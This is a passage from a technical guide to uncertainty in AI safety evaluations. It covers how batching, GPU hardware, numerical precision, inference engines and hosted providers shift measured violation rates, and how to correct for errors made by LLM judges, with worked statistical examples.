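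An evaluator who needs 5,000 responses may accept even a tenfold slowdown, but a provider with many customers has good reason to leave deterministic mode off. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a server's total output fell by 56% when one request that needed a deterministic answer was added to ten that did not, because the entire batch had to use the slower kernels. A safety test in deterministic mode may therefore be run under conditions that customers never encounter, and Kadadekar recommends testing with the batch setting and kernels that the service uses.

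Switching the mode on also does not guarantee that it works. vLLM's documentation, *Batch Invariance*, describes the feature as beta and lists the models on which it has passed tests. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared logits for the same prompts in different batches, using two attention kernels, FlashAttention-3 and Triton. The table gives the number of comparisons, out of 296, in which all logits were bit-identical.

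| Engine and attention kernel | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, standard mode | 177 | 70 |
| vLLM, invariant mode, FlashAttention-3 | 296 | 193 |
| vLLM, invariant mode, Triton | 296 | 242 |
| SGLang, standard mode | 156 | 81 |
| SGLang, deterministic mode, FlashAttention-3 | 296 | 206 |
| SGLang, deterministic mode, Triton | 296 | 256 |

Gemma 3 is not on the list of models tested with vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Some of its layers use only the most recent part of a text, and how FlashAttention-3 handles this limit depends on the longest text in the batch, so one long request can affect the others. A difference in the last bit rarely changes a token, but evaluators should still test the mode on their own model. The mode also does not guarantee identical results if the number of GPUs changes. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training–Inference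 Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with additional kernels.

### Near ties under deterministic inference

Batch-invariant kernels settle each near tie the same way every time, but the near ties remain. The outcome depends on details such as the size of the parts the attention kernel splits its work into, and nothing about the model makes a size of 256 more correct than 512.

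This happened in Xin and colleagues' tests of Detent. They used settings that split the attention sums only at the lowest of the three load levels. The texts at the two higher levels were identical, but they could differ from those at the lowest level. Both sets were perfectly reproducible.

Suppose 12 of the 500 prompts in a test at temperature zero are near ties between refusal and compliance, each equally likely to go either way. The number of violations among them has a standard deviation of √(12 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 1.7 prompts, which is 0.35 percentage points of the violation rate. On an ordinary server, reruns under different loads would reveal some of this scatter. With batch-invariant kernels, this random error becomes systematic. An evaluator might find 4 violations among the 12 prompts in every run and conclude that the uncertainty is zero, while another evaluator with different kernel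 settings might find 9 in every run.

If the definition of the measurand specifies one serving stack and its kernel settings, the 4 violations are part of the result. If the result should describe the model's weights on any stack, the uncertainty of 0.35 points remains, and the evaluator can estimate it only by changing the settings, such as by repeating the test with another attention kernel. Where the product samples its responses, testing with many seeds works better, because both outcomes of a near tie then appear in the data in roughly the right proportions.

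A default setting in SGLang can defeat this purpose. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the deterministic mode uses a sampling seed of 42 unless the user supplies another. An evaluator who requests 10 responses to a prompt without changing the seed may therefore get 10 copies of one response, which would make the estimated variation within prompts zero.

### A paired test for the batch entry

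An evaluator who controls the server can measure the effect of batching by running the same prompts under two batch conditions and comparing each pair of responses. The procedure below combines Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's identity control with Kadadekar's comparison of labels.

1. Fix the model, hardware, software, prompts and sampling settings. If the temperature is above zero, use the same set of seeds in both conditions, with a different seed for each of the 10 responses.
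2. Send every request alone and save the responses. Clear or disable the cache, because a repeated prompt may otherwise follow a different calculation from the first one.
3. Repeat this step exactly. The texts should all be identical. If they are not, something other than batching is changing them, and the evaluator has to find it before going on.
4. Send the same requests in batches of the size that the service normally uses, together with other prompts of varying length. Check the server's logs to make sure that the requests really shared a batch. Try at least two or three batch sizes, since the effect can vanish at some sizes by accident.
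5. Label the responses without telling the judge which condition produced them. Give identical texts the same label automatically, so that an inconsistent judge can't create false changes, and have a person read every pair whose label changed.

Suppose the evaluator in the worked example obtained the rate of 3.7% by sending requests one at a time, and the paired test in batches of 32 gives these invented results:

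| | Safe in the batch | Violation in the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Safe alone | 4,775 | 40 |
| Violation alone | 30 | 155 |

The violation rate in the batch is 195 / 5,000, or 3.9%. Let b be the number of responses that became violations, c the number that became safe and N the number of pairs. The shift in the violation rate and its standard error are

d = (b − c) / N

s = √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

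Here d is 0.20 percentage points and s is 0.17. If the evaluator had used new seeds for the second condition, the standard error would have been about 0.29 points, because the random draws would have differed as well.

McNemar's test, which Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty use for paired comparisons, depends only on the 70 responses that changed. If batching had no overall effect on the rate, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 30 would occur more than a quarter of the time. The data are therefore compatible with no shift in the rate.

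The evaluator can correct the result to 3.9% and enter 0.17 points in the budget as the standard uncertainty of the correction. Alternatively, the evaluator can leave the result at 3.7% and enter √(d² + s²), or 0.26 points, which covers both the uncorrected shift d and the uncertainty s in its size. If the test covered several batch sizes, the largest shift is a cautious choice for d. No correction is necessary if the main test ran under the service's normal load. The scatter between the 10 responses to each prompt then includes some of the variation from batching, and a separate entry would count that variation twice.

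Both formulas treat the 5,000 pairs as independent. If most of the changes come from a few prompts, the evaluator should use the clustered standard error for s, with the prompts as clusters.

A test at temperature zero has only one pair per prompt and may show no changes. By the rule of three, 500 prompts without a change are still consistent with a flip rate of up to 0.6%. If the true rate is 0.16%, as in Kadadekar's corrected estimate, the evaluator would need almost 1,900 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing even one flip. Recording the logit gaps first and concentrating on prompts with a near tie in the opening tokens can be more efficient, because those tokens often determine whether the model refuses or complies. The flip rate among these prompts will be higher than in the full set, so the evaluator has to scale it down before using it in the budget.

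An evaluator who rents access can't set the batch size and so can't run the identity control or the paired test. Repeating the evaluation at busy and quiet times gives some indication of the batch effect, but the difference will also include the effect of any other change the provider made in between. The provider could run the paired test on its own servers and publish the shift for each model.

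## Variation from hardware, numerical precision and inference software

Batch-invariant kernels make a response independent of the other requests on the server, but only while the GPUs and software stay the same. Another evaluator may get different responses from the same weights by using a different type of GPU, splitting the model across more GPUs, using a lower-precision numerical format or choosing another inference engine.

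### Numerical formats

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit stores the sign, several store the exponent (the order of magnitude), and the rest store the mantissa (the digits). A longer mantissa means smaller gaps between the numbers the format can represent.

| Format | Total bits | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Gap just above 1 | Gap around 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
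| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | 0.125 |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.016 |
| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.0000019 |

BF16 is common in language models because it needs half the memory of FP32 but covers the same range of magnitudes. However, it is less precise. Between 16 and 32 it can represent only multiples of 0.125, so the logit that Qi and colleagues saw fall from 24.625 to 24.5 moved by a single step. If the exact logits of two tokens differ by less than this, they can round to the same number, and the engine's tie-breaking rule then determines which token is chosen.

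The gaps between adjacent representable numbers are 65,536 times smaller in FP32 than in BF16. The order of additions still affects rounding, but the errors are rarely large enough to reverse the ranking of two tokens.

### GPU types and GPU counts

GPU types differ in their number of cores and their instructions for multiplying matrices, so an inference engine may split the same sum differently on each. Spreading a model over several GPUs also changes the order of the additions, because each GPU computes part of a sum and the partial results are added afterwards.

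In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, the June 2025 version of their paper, Yuan, Li and colleagues measured the combined effect of hardware and batch size on scores under greedy decoding. They used vLLM to run four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in 12 configurations: two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table gives the standard deviation of each model's 12 scores, in percentage points, on AIME'24, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, and MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

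| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

AIME'24 has so few problems that each is worth 3.3 points, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points corresponds to fewer than three problems. On MATH500 and a set of easy programming tasks, the standard deviations in BF16 ranged from 0.8 to 2.3 points.

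Even so, a standard deviation of 9.15 points is large for a test without random draws. If a coin toss had decided whether each of the 30 answers was correct in each configuration, the standard deviation would have been √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or 9.1 points. In a long chain of reasoning, a new configuration seems to act much like a new random draw. On MATH500, more than 90% of this model's responses diverged between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. At one point where responses diverged, "know" had a probability of 49.8% and "have" 43.9% in one configuration, while "have" was ahead by 0.01 percentage points in another.

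Averaging should remove most of an effect like this, and the results with sampling suggest it does. At a temperature of 0.7, the same model's average AIME'24 score in BF16 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six configurations when averaged over 16 runs, but only 0.4 points over 64 runs. A lasting effect of the hardware on accuracy would not have shrunk with more runs. Yuan and colleagues attribute this variation largely to limited precision, but the standard deviation was still 0.7 points in FP32 with 64 runs, so much of it is probably ordinary sampling noise. In a safety test with many seeds, the response term of the two-level formula already covers this kind of variation, so the budget needs a separate entry only for a lasting shift in the violation rate.

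It is hard to predict which setup will cause the most variation. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities varied more with four GPUs than with two, and more with small batches than with large ones. Fu and colleagues found the opposite for batch size, and almost the same amount of variation on each of four types of GPU. But they only compared runs on the same type of GPU, so their finding doesn't show that different types give the same results.

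*Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Qwen3-14B on a single type of GPU and on a mixture of types. On the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the mean score was 61.7% on the single type and 60.1% on the mixture, and the standard deviation between runs rose from 5.4 to 6.8 points. Subtracting the variances, as in the ISO 5725 model, suggests that the mixture added variation with a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. On the much larger GSM8K, the equivalent figure was only 0.6 points. The GPQA-Diamond figures may be too high. Independent answers to 198 questions could produce a standard deviation of at most 3.5 points, so something other than sampling must have varied even on the single type of GPU, and it may have varied more in the mixture.

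Running the whole test in FP32 would remove most of the numerical variation, but it roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 for each calculation, which takes 34% less memory than full FP32 and keeps the share of diverging responses below 3.4%. LayerCast is useful for comparing two versions of a model. It is less suitable for estimating how often a product that runs in BF16 gives harmful answers, because the product may choose a different token when two are almost equally likely.

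### Inference engines

Changing the engine can have a much larger effect than changing the GPU. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five engines with a reference implementation, Hugging Face's Transformers library. They kept the weights, GPU, FP16 format and prompts the same, and used greedy decoding with a batch size of one. The largest gap, 16.6 percentage points, was in the GSM8K scores of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The model's score on each engine was the same in all 12 runs, so repeating the test on one engine would not have revealed the gap.

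| Engine | Score on an H100 GPU (%) | Score on an L40 GPU (%) | H100 score after correcting one default (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 78.5 | 78.0 | |
| vLLM | 78.3 | 78.5 | |
| SGLang | 78.2 | 78.9 | |
| llama.cpp | 78.2 | 78.2 | |
| LMDeploy | 73.5 | 73.3 | 78.2 (extra token removed) |
| Ollama | 61.9 | 61.7 | 69.2 (extra token removed) or 73.5 (penalty switched off) |

The two low scores come mainly from default settings. LMDeploy and Ollama both inserted an extra beginning-of-text token, and Ollama did so even in a mode that should leave the prompt unchanged. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which makes a token less likely if it has already appeared. The penalty probably harms calculations because they have to repeat numbers. Pape and colleagues corrected Ollama's two defaults only one at a time, so it is not clear whether correcting both would close the gap.

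Correcting such defaults can greatly change the estimated uncertainty. The six H100 scores have a standard deviation of 6.6 points, which falls to 0.1 points when Ollama's score is excluded and LMDeploy's corrected score is used. Replacing the H100 with an L40 changed each engine's score by at most one point, both for this model and for Llama 3.1 8B.

Numerical differences remain after the defaults are dealt with, and they are easier to see on a small test. On GPQA-Diamond, the same model scored between 31.3% and 35.9% on the engines other than Ollama, a gap of nine questions. Pape and colleagues looked for causes by switching off features one at a time. Turning off prefix caching, which reuses stored results when prompts begin with the same text, raised the model's score by 3.5 points on Ollama but lowered it by 0.5 on llama.cpp. When two tokens had identical logits, LMDeploy's choice depended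 on which GPU thread finished first, and a patch that always chose the lowest-numbered token cut the score by 3.5 points. None of the numerical optimisations consistently raised or lowered scores.

An evaluator should therefore treat the two causes differently. The evaluator can find and correct many differences in defaults by comparing the exact tokens that each engine passes to the model and listing every sampling setting, including those left at their default values. But if a product runs on an engine with an unusual default, correcting it would make the test less realistic, because the product's users receive responses generated with that setting. Numerical drift has no predictable direction, so it belongs in the uncertainty budget.

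Pape and colleagues also ran JailbreakBench, a safety test that measures how often a model complies with harmful requests. The attack success rate of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B differed by 8.9 percentage points between engines, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attacks consistently on all of them. The DeepSeek model complied about half the time (51.8% on vLLM), so many of its answers were probably borderline. A model with a violation rate of 3.7% has fewer borderline answers and may vary less. The DeepSeek model is also sensitive to the faulty defaults, and Pape and colleagues did not repeat the safety test with the defaults corrected, so numerical drift may account for only a small part of the gap.

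Readers often can't check which inference engine produced a published result. Pape and colleagues used a language model to search more than 35,000 papers from leading machine-learning conferences between 2023 and 2025, and found 9,018 that ran openly available language models. A quarter of these were published without code, and only 36% of the papers without code named the engine. Among the papers with a working GitHub repository, almost a third did not list the software versions needed to recreate the set-up.

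### Different tokens, same average

A rerun from October 2026 was more reassuring, because accuracy barely changed when the GPU did. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) tested a small 1.7-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, using the same requests and the same batch-invariant server at temperature zero. The tokens differed in about 58% of the responses, but no accuracy score changed by more than 1.0 percentage point. Of 54 confidence intervals for the difference in accuracy, 2 excluded zero, which is about what chance alone would produce. All nine statistical verdicts that Xu and Chen had specified in advance also stayed the same.

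Ollama's final answers differed from those of the reference implementation on only 27% of the GSM8K problems, about 360 in all, but the number of correct answers fell by 219, so most of the changes must have been from a correct answer to an incorrect one. In Xu and Chen's test, by contrast, many of the differences did not affect the final answer, and the rest largely cancelled out.

The same distinction applies to a violation rate. Suppose a new GPU changes the labels of 2% of the 5,000 responses in the worked example, or 100 labels. If each change is independent and equally likely to go either way, the net change has a standard deviation of √100 = 10 responses, or 0.2 percentage points. With 50,000 responses, the standard deviation would be 0.06 points. But if 60 of every 100 changes are from safe to violation, the rate rises by 0.4 points on average, and a larger test will not reduce this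 shift. Evaluators should count the changes in each direction, as in the paired test for batching, because the share of texts that differ does not reliably indicate how much the rate has shifted.

Xu and Chen's result covers one model and two GPUs of the same architecture, and they don't claim it holds more widely. It also concerns accuracy, where a shift of one percentage point would be minor for most scores. The same shift would be more than a quarter of a violation rate of 3.7%.

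### Hosted models

Evaluators who rent access to a model have less control over the hardware, numerical precision and software. Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that a model's name does not identify what customers use, which is a particular provider's endpoint and changes over time. A provider can alter the inference engine, the GPUs or the hidden instructions that precede each prompt. It can also quantize the weights, storing them with fewer bits (often 8 or 4) to save memory. Rounding during a calculation disturbs the results slightly, but quantization changes the weights themselves, so it can shift the violation rate in one direction.

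Some evaluators reach models through a router, a service that passes each request to one of several providers. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) used the router OpenRouter to classify sentences from British party manifestos. They sent each sentence 100 times at temperature zero to eight models, hosted by a total of 33 providers. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of the sentences received the same label every time. This criterion is strict, because a sentence fails it if even one of its 100 labels differs. On the researchers' own hardware, however, every label was repeatable.

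For five of the eight models, most of the variation was within individual providers, so using a single provider is sensible but not sufficient. Collecting more responses doesn't solve the problem either, because routers don't assign requests to providers at random. If one provider is down on the day of a second test, the router sends its requests to another, and the evaluator may mistake the effect of the new provider for a change in the model.

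Differences between inference providers have already damaged at least one published safety paper. A July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *not pinning your openrouter provider might invalidate your …*, describes a 2025 conference paper on whether the reasoning of AI models is legible. Another researcher repeated the work and found that providers with apparently the same level of quantization produced reasoning of very different quality. The paper's author accepted that faulty inference set-ups had contaminated the results and that some conclusions lacked good evidence. Price is an unreliable guide to quality. For one version of Llama 3.3, the most expensive provider used an 8-bit format while a cheaper one kept the original BF16.

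An evaluator can watch for changes by sending the same reference prompts before, during and after the test. If the provider reveals token probabilities, this costs very little. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that a one-token prompt and the probabilities for a one-token response were enough to detect a single step of further training. The probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method compares two sets of repeated measurements statistically instead of looking for an exact match. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops a method for providers that return only text.

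These methods can show that something has changed, but not whether the violation rate has. A harmless one-token prompt would also miss a new filter that acts only on dangerous requests. The evaluator should therefore add harmful prompts that produce violations about half the time, because a small change in the logits shifts probabilities near 50% the most. With 20 such prompts and 10 responses to each, the weekly rate has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so a difference of about 10 points between two weeks would be statistically significant. If a change appears, the evaluator needs to repeat the full test.

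Records from the provider can help date a change. Some services return a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the current set-up, and some routers name the provider that handled each request. Others give almost no such information. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) could document only the model name requested and the dates of the result files, because the service supplied no permanent identifier for the model version.

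Evaluators can also run the same prompts through a second provider as a check. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b 32 times on each of several providers and found surprising differences in performance. If two providers give clearly different violation rates, an evaluator with access to the weights can run the model on hardware with known settings to find out which provider's results are unusual. This is rarely possible with a closed model.

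### A budget entry from a few stacks

If the result is meant to hold for a set of weights on any serving stack, the evaluator can repeat the test on several stacks and use the spread of the results. Suppose the main test in the worked example gave 3.7%, and tests on two other stacks, with the same 500 prompts but new seeds, gave 3.4% and 4.3%. The evaluator has already checked all three stacks for differences in their default settings.

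1. The mean is 3.8%, and the variance of the three rates is (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.21.
2. Part of this comes from the random draw of responses, which gives each rate a standard uncertainty of 0.21 percentage points, or a variance of 0.04.
3. Subtracting this leaves 0.17. The standard deviation between stacks is √0.17, or 0.41 percentage points.

The entry for the stack is 0.41 points if the evaluator reports the 3.7% from the first stack, or 0.41 / √3 = 0.24 points if the evaluator reports the mean of all three. The choice of prompts doesn't affect this calculation, because all three stacks received the same ones. If the tests had used the same seeds, some of the sampling noise would have been common to all three, and step 2 would have subtracted too much.

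An entry based on three stacks is very rough. Fu and colleagues give the approximate standard error of a standard deviation σ from N results as

σ / √(2(N − 1))

The standard error of the standard deviation is half of the standard deviation for three stacks and about a third for six. If results from different stacks follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of the three rates (0.46 points before the subtraction) runs from 0.24 to 2.9 points. The multiplier for a 95% interval around their mean is 4.30 instead of 1.96, which gives 3.8% ± 1.1 percentage points. This interval does not yet include uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

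The formula also assumes that the stacks are a random sample, which they almost never are. Pape and colleagues found 200 inference engines and chose five that were popular and could run in the same software environment. They left out TensorRT-LLM, a widely used engine from Nvidia, because it conflicted with some of the others. Engines also share code. Ollama was built on llama.cpp, so testing both provides less information than testing two unrelated engines. Three popular engines that share many kernels may agree closely and still differ from the one a customer uses. Hardware samples have the same problem, as Yuan and colleagues' 12 configurations included only two types of GPU.

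More tests on the same few engines won't correct this. The evaluator can choose stacks that differ as much as possible, such as engines with separate code and GPUs from different manufacturers, and treat the calculated entry as a minimum if the stacks are similar. Alternatively, the evaluator can narrow the measurand. Yang and colleagues point out that pooled results are meaningful only if the evaluator specifies how often each configuration occurs. If a regulator asks for the average violation rate on three named stacks, weighted by their share of users, the evaluator can test all three, so the choice of stacks adds no uncertainty. The result then applies only to the tested versions of those stacks.

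## Errors from the judge and the wording of prompts

Two evaluators can collect identical responses and still report different violation rates, because their judges may label the responses differently. The judge is part of the measuring instrument, so an evaluator has to correct for its errors. Rewording the judge's instructions can change only the labels, while rewording the test prompts can change the responses.

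### Sensitivity and specificity

A judge can miss a violation or flag a safe response. Its sensitivity (Se) is the share of true violations that it flags, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of safe responses that it passes. A true violation here is a response that a panel of experts would call a violation.

If the true violation rate is θ, the judge correctly flags a share θ × Se of all responses and wrongly flags a share (1 − θ)(1 − Sp). The flagged rate p is the sum of the two:

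p = θ × Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language model judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula in terms of the false positive rate, 1 − Sp, and notes that it assumes the judge does better than random guessing.

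In the worked example, the judge flags 3.7% of responses. If its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 99%, the corrected rate is (0.037 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.027 / 0.89, or 3.0%. The table applies these rates to the 5,000 responses.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True violations | 137 | 15 | 152 |
| Safe responses | 48 | 4,800 | 4,848 |
| Total | 185 | 4,815 | 5,000 |

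The judge misses 10% of the violations and wrongly flags only 1% of the safe responses. But there are 32 times as many safe responses as violations, so false alarms outnumber misses by about three to one, and about a quarter of the flags are wrong. With these error rates, the flagged rate is too high when the true rate is below 9.1% and too low when it is above.

When violations are rare, the corrected rate depends mostly on the judge's specificity. If the specificity were 98% instead of 99%, the corrected rate would fall from 3.0% to 1.9%. If the sensitivity were 80% instead of 90%, the rate would rise only from 3.0% to 3.4%.

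Repeating the test doesn't remove the bias from false alarms, and it increases the bias in the any-of-k rate. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers and these false alarms are independent, a model that never breaks the rule would still appear to have an any-of-10 rate of 9.6% and an any-of-100 rate of 63%.

Some judges are much less specific than the one in the example. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on the safety of models that process audio, compares a judge's labels with human labels for 500 responses. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 unsafe responses (a sensitivity of 98%) but also 43 of the 314 safe ones (a specificity of 86%), apparently because it reacted to the topic rather than to what the response said. A judge with this specificity would flag about 14% of the responses from a perfectly safe model. However, the sample included deliberate attacks, and the judge might do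 better on plain refusals.

### Estimating the judge's error rates

An evaluator can estimate sensitivity and specificity by having people label some of the responses. Suppose the evaluator in the worked example collects two more responses to each of the 500 prompts and has both people and the judge label all 1,000. People find 30 violations, and the judge flags 27 of them. The judge also flags 10 of the 970 safe responses. The sensitivity is 90%, the specificity is 99.0% and the corrected rate is again 3.0%.

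The corrected rate inherits the uncertainty of these estimates. With m₁ human-labelled violations and m₀ human-labelled safe responses, Lee and colleagues' formula becomes

u² = [u_p² + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where u_p is the standard uncertainty of the flagged rate. They calculate u_p as if all responses were independent, so for repeated responses the evaluator should take it from the two-level formula instead. For these 500 prompts, it was 0.21 percentage points.

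- The random draw of responses contributes 0.21 / 0.89, or 0.24 percentage points.
- The specificity contributes 0.35 points.
- The sensitivity contributes 0.18 points, even though it rests on only 30 violations.

The judge's two error rates together contribute 0.40 points, more than the random draw does. Halving that contribution would take about 4,000 human labels. If the evaluator can choose which responses people label, Lee and colleagues suggest a ratio of safe responses to violations that depends on the flagged rate and the judge's errors. Here the ratio is about eight to one.

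In their simulations, a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% labelled 1,000 responses, and 200 human labels were used for the correction. The usual 95% intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. But when Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on people's preferences between chatbot answers, none was accurate enough for the corrected result to be more precise than one based on the human labels alone.

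The calculation also treats the human labels as correct. Vij and colleagues report that annotators in the international network's multilingual exercise sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. If annotators wrongly pass a few violations that the judge flags, the judge's specificity will look lower than it is, and the corrected rate will be too low.

### Prediction-powered inference

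Prediction-powered inference uses the same human labels without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The evaluator measures how much the judge's rate differs from the human rate on the labelled responses, then subtracts this difference from the judge's rate on the main test. In the example, the judge flagged 37 of the 1,000 labelled responses and people flagged 30, a difference of 0.7 percentage points. The corrected rate is 3.7% − 0.7% = 3.0%.

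The uncertainty of the difference depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. They disagreed on 13 of the 1,000 responses, which gives a standard uncertainty of √((0.013 − 0.007²) / 1,000), or 0.36 points. Combining this in quadrature with the 0.21 points from the main test gives 0.42 points for prediction-powered inference, compared with 0.46 for the Rogan–Gladen correction. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance of the two methods in large samples.

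A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and adds λ times the gap between the judge's rate on the main test and its rate on the labelled responses. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 leaves only the human rate. If the judge is poor, the best λ is close to 0, so the result relies on the human labels.

Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled responses to resemble those in the main test. Suppose the evaluator reuses an older set with 500 violations and 500 safe responses. The same judge would flag 450 of the violations and 5 of the safe responses, a rate of 45.5%, which is 4.5 percentage points below the human rate of 50%. Prediction-powered inference would then add 4.5 points to the judge's 3.7% in the main test and wrongly give 8.2%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 3.0%, because it needs only the judge's two error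 rates to stay the same, as Lee and colleagues emphasise. Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice when people label a random sample of the test's own responses, and Rogan–Gladen is better when the labels come from a set with a different mix.

### When the correction fails

The Rogan–Gladen correction can produce impossible rates, below 0% or above 100%. If the judge's specificity were 96%, the judge would flag 4% of the responses from a perfectly safe model, and a flagged rate of 3.7% would give a corrected rate of −0.3%. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), which applies the correction to accuracy scores, 30 of 35 corrected scores were above 100%. Software that cuts off such values at 0% or 100% hides a warning that the estimated error rates don't fit the data.

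A more dangerous failure is a corrected rate that looks plausible but is wrong, which can happen when error rates estimated on one model's responses are applied to another's. Suppose two models both have a true violation rate of 3.0%, but model A explains its refusals at length, and the judge's specificity is only 98% for A compared with 99% for B. The judge flags 4.6% of A's responses and 3.7% of B's. If the evaluator corrects both with B's error rates, the corrected rates are 4.1% for A and 3.0% for B. A seems clearly worse although the models are equally safe, and the correction has slightly widened the gap between them.

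Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case in a test where the judge marked answers to biology questions as correct or incorrect. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's uncorrected labels put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the labels with a single set of error rates for both models increased this false deficit to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3. PPI++, with separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points.

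The judge was too poor at this task. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by J = Se + Sp − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction divides by J, so a low J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. In the worked example J is 0.89, so the magnification is slight, but a one-point mismatch in specificity still matters when the violation rate is 3%.

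*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested safety judges on 6,442 human-verified samples and found that their reliability varied with the attack, the model under attack and the topic. It concludes that, on average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin toss on these adversarial tests and greatly overestimated how often attacks succeeded. In the multilingual exercise, by contrast, the judge was often too lenient and tended to pass responses that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. Vij and colleagues report that it disagreed with human annotators on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 8.3% in French.

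An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge's errors make a model look worse, or apply a correction from one language or topic to another. The safest approach is to have people label a random sample for each model and each major topic they want to compare. This is expensive because precise estimates need many labels. An estimate of specificity from 100 safe responses has a standard error of about one percentage point.

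### Disagreement between judges

An evaluator can find out how much a result depends on the choice of judge even without human labels. Messing (2026) did this in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, using prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Four models each responded to 36 prompts, three from each of 12 hazard categories. Dropping three refusals left 141 items, each a prompt with one fixed response.

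Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) then labelled every item as safe or unsafe. Each judge labelled each item eight times for every combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. This produced 141 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 8 = 50,760 labels and cost about $12. Because the responses never changed, all the variation in an item's labels came from the judging.

Messing split the total variance into components, much as the two-level formula separates prompts from responses. The largest, at 43.9%, was the interaction between items and judges, meaning disagreement over particular responses. Two judges can agree on the overall rate, each flagging 6% of the responses, but flag different ones. Judges unanimously rated most items safe, and the disagreement came from about 6% that were borderline. The wording of the instructions and the temperature each accounted for less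 than 5% of the variance.

A typical evaluation uses one judge, one wording and one temperature, and calculates the standard error from the spread between items. Messing did this for each of the 45 combinations. The usual standard error was on average 43% smaller than one that included the other sources of variation. Only 80% of the nominal 95% intervals based on the usual standard error contained the average over all combinations, compared with 93% of the wider intervals based on the larger one.

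The 43.9% figure depends on the statistical scale. Messing's main analysis treats the labels as the numbers 0 and 1. The interaction makes up 87% of the variance on the log-odds scale, which NIST recommends for yes-or-no results. The table shows both versions. Its first row differs slightly from 43.9% because it leaves out the fixed differences between judges and between temperatures.

| Source of variation | Share on the 0–1 scale | Share on the log-odds scale |
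|---|---|---|
| Items and judges (interaction) | 44.2% | 87.0% |
| Repeats of the same combination | 28.5% | 1.8% |
| Items within a hazard category | 17.9% | 7.2% |
| Hazard categories | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Items and instruction wording (interaction) | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Everything else | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The interaction's share of the variance also depends on the judges, and three is very few. It was 23.8% with the original three judges, but a separate check found 60.6% with three leading closed models and 28.3% with three open ones, so better judges did not agree more. The small share for wording is probably a minimum, because a language model wrote the variants as close paraphrases, and people writing instructions independently would vary the wording more. The 141 items also come from only 36 prompts, so they contain less independent information than 141 unrelated items would.

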